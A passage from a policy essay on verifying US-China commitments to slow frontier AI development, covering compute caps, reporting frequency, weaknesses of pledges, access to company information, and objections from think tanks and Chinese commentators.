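Some chips might also be at undeclared sites, or in other countries where the companies rent them. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 per cent would be 10,000 chips in this example, which is too few to make much difference to a 20 per cent limit but enough to reach MIRI's 10²⁴ threshold in little more than a day.

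The country could also exploit the wording of its pledge. If the 20 per cent limit were a yearly average, it could use all its chips for research for ten weeks. If its stock of chips tripled in a year, its research allowance would grow from 200,000 to 600,000. China's 2020 climate pledge had this second weakness, because it limited only emissions per unit of output. A stronger AI pledge would cap both the number and the share of chips used for research, and would apply every day.

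### Two years is too long

The electrical capacity of the chips OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. If a country's capacity grew at that rate and it reported every two years, it would have more than nine times as much capacity at its second report as at its first. The ten weeks of full-time research could begin and end between reports without anyone noticing.

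Policy also changes quickly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the American government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. The government had lifted the restrictions by mid-July. On the Paris Agreement's timetable, other governments might not have asked about this until two or three years later.

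An AI review would need different deadlines for different kinds of information. Test results could be due before each release, chip totals every month or quarter, and incident reports within days, as some American states already require. Limits on research or self-improvement would probably need continuous monitoring. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, like the Allied staffs who planned operations together in the Second World War, rather than diplomats who only sign a treaty. A yearly public report could still help voters and legislators, but it would come too late to stop a dangerous project.

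### How far the comparison with climate holds

Fewer countries lead in AI than emit greenhouse gases on a large scale. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could start an agreement and draw in nearly every other country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused without enforcing the agreement on other countries, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Two leaders can watch each other closely, and neither can assume that its restraint makes no difference. But criticism from 190 other governments is unlikely to matter much to either.

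Whether better information would lead to restraint depends on what the two governments want. Kokotajlo argues that AI threatens the country that builds it far more than nuclear weapons threaten their owner. If both governments believed this, each would prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead, and convincing evidence about the other could be enough for both to hold back, as in Kydd's model. If one of them thought winning the race would bring lasting dominance, it would keep racing whatever the reviewers found.

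Private companies hold most of the facts about AI, so a government would need more help to report on AI than to count its power stations. An employee of METR describes this difficulty in the blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR assessed the risk of companies losing control of their AI, it had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers and communications staff checked the answers, and the companies could censor what METR published. A friend of the employee compared it to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" A national report on AI would rely on the same kind of answers unless the government could demand more. This may be why Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

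Companies' rivals and employees also know a lot about them. Epoch's main evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025 was a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report by IFP, an American think tank. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Scrutiny at home could therefore put pressure on the American government, but Chinese campaigners have much less freedom to hold their government to a published pledge.

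AI has military value, so reviews of AI commitments face the same trade-off between transparency and security as arms control. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Large data centres are easier to inspect, but the same one may serve both an army and a hospital. Governments might have to exclude military computers from the review, and a country that wanted to cheat could then use those computers for its research.

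Compute is also a less stable unit than carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will do about as much harm as a tonne emitted now, but better methods keep letting developers do more with the same amount of compute. A country could keep the same limit for five years while the models it trained became much more dangerous. Reviewers would need to revise the limits and test what the models can do.

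AI commitments differ from climate commitments most in how much damage a single failure could do. A country that misses its climate target adds a little to warming and can do more later. Supporters of strict AI agreements fear that one uncontrolled system could do permanent damage, so a high average rate of compliance would not reassure them. If five developers each had a 95 per cent chance of respecting a limit in any given year, independently of one another, the chance of all five doing so for five years would be only 28 per cent. Publicity after a breach would be useless if the damage could not be undone, so a review of such risks has to detect preparations for a breach, and someone must have the power to stop them.

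### Objections

Writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the US-China talks should avoid commitments altogether. They want officials and technical experts to compare ways of testing models and preventing misuse, without bargaining or even aiming for shared norms. They think a 2024 meeting in Geneva achieved little because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials. Because trust is now so low, they would postpone limits on AI until regular contact has restored some trust. They would follow the example of the 2024 statement on keeping nuclear decisions under human control, which each country made for its own reasons.

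This approach suits measures that both governments would take anyway, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. It can't produce restraint that only makes sense for one country if the other does the same. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) therefore urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown, and IFP wants them to use the talks to prepare verification measures. These positions are closer than they look, because experts could develop and test inspection equipment without either government agreeing to any limit. Harack argues that this early work would make later agreements cheaper and safer.

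Critics of Plan A say that it lacks a way to make decisions. If China thought an American training method was dangerous and the United States disagreed, openness would give them evidence but no procedure for settling the dispute. Each could threaten to destroy the other's data centres, and might use the same threat in unrelated disputes. Governments usually sign agreements to make such contests more predictable, and a missile launch is much easier to recognise than the start of a dangerous leap in AI. The plan's proponents reply that they would welcome a better procedure, and that openness would be an improvement even without one. The second point is persuasive for openness but less so for the threat of destruction. A decision procedure would also be hard to design, because with two members each could block the other, and with three the third would decide any dispute between the other two.

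Another objection is that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and that the company was still buying vast amounts of compute. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told the newspaper that safety rules would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders. Some Americans have similar suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the company winning the race should help decide its speed.

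The Global Times has an interest here, because Chinese companies would gain if only American ones slowed down. A selfish motive would not make the risks less real, though, and asking whom a proposal would restrain is more useful than questioning motives. Amodei's first step applies to Anthropic before anyone else, but according to the newspaper, he also supports continued controls on chip exports to China and wants democracies to keep their lead. If the Chinese government accepted those terms, it would be agreeing to stay behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that it would accept permanent second place and argues that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Plan A is meant to let other countries catch up, which gives China a better reason to join but gives leading American companies a reason to oppose it.

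Finally, publicity could spread dangerous knowledge. The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that about two-thirds of new methods would leak to secret projects under total research transparency, compared with about 14 per cent if researchers worked in sealed data centres. It accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and because transparency would let far more people find mistakes in the companies' safety arguments. Companies would also have less reason to look for better methods if they had to share them immediately. But the trade-off depends on how much compute a secret project could get. If better methods let a secret project build a dangerous model with only a few thousand chips, publishing those methods could be disastrous.

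Governments can avoid much of this danger by publishing less than Plan A proposes. None of the five pledges in the ranking requires a country to publish its training methods. A country could publicly report its chip totals, research share, test results and incidents, and show the machines and the most sensitive findings only to inspectors. Outside scientists would then find fewer mistakes, and the public would have to trust the inspectors.
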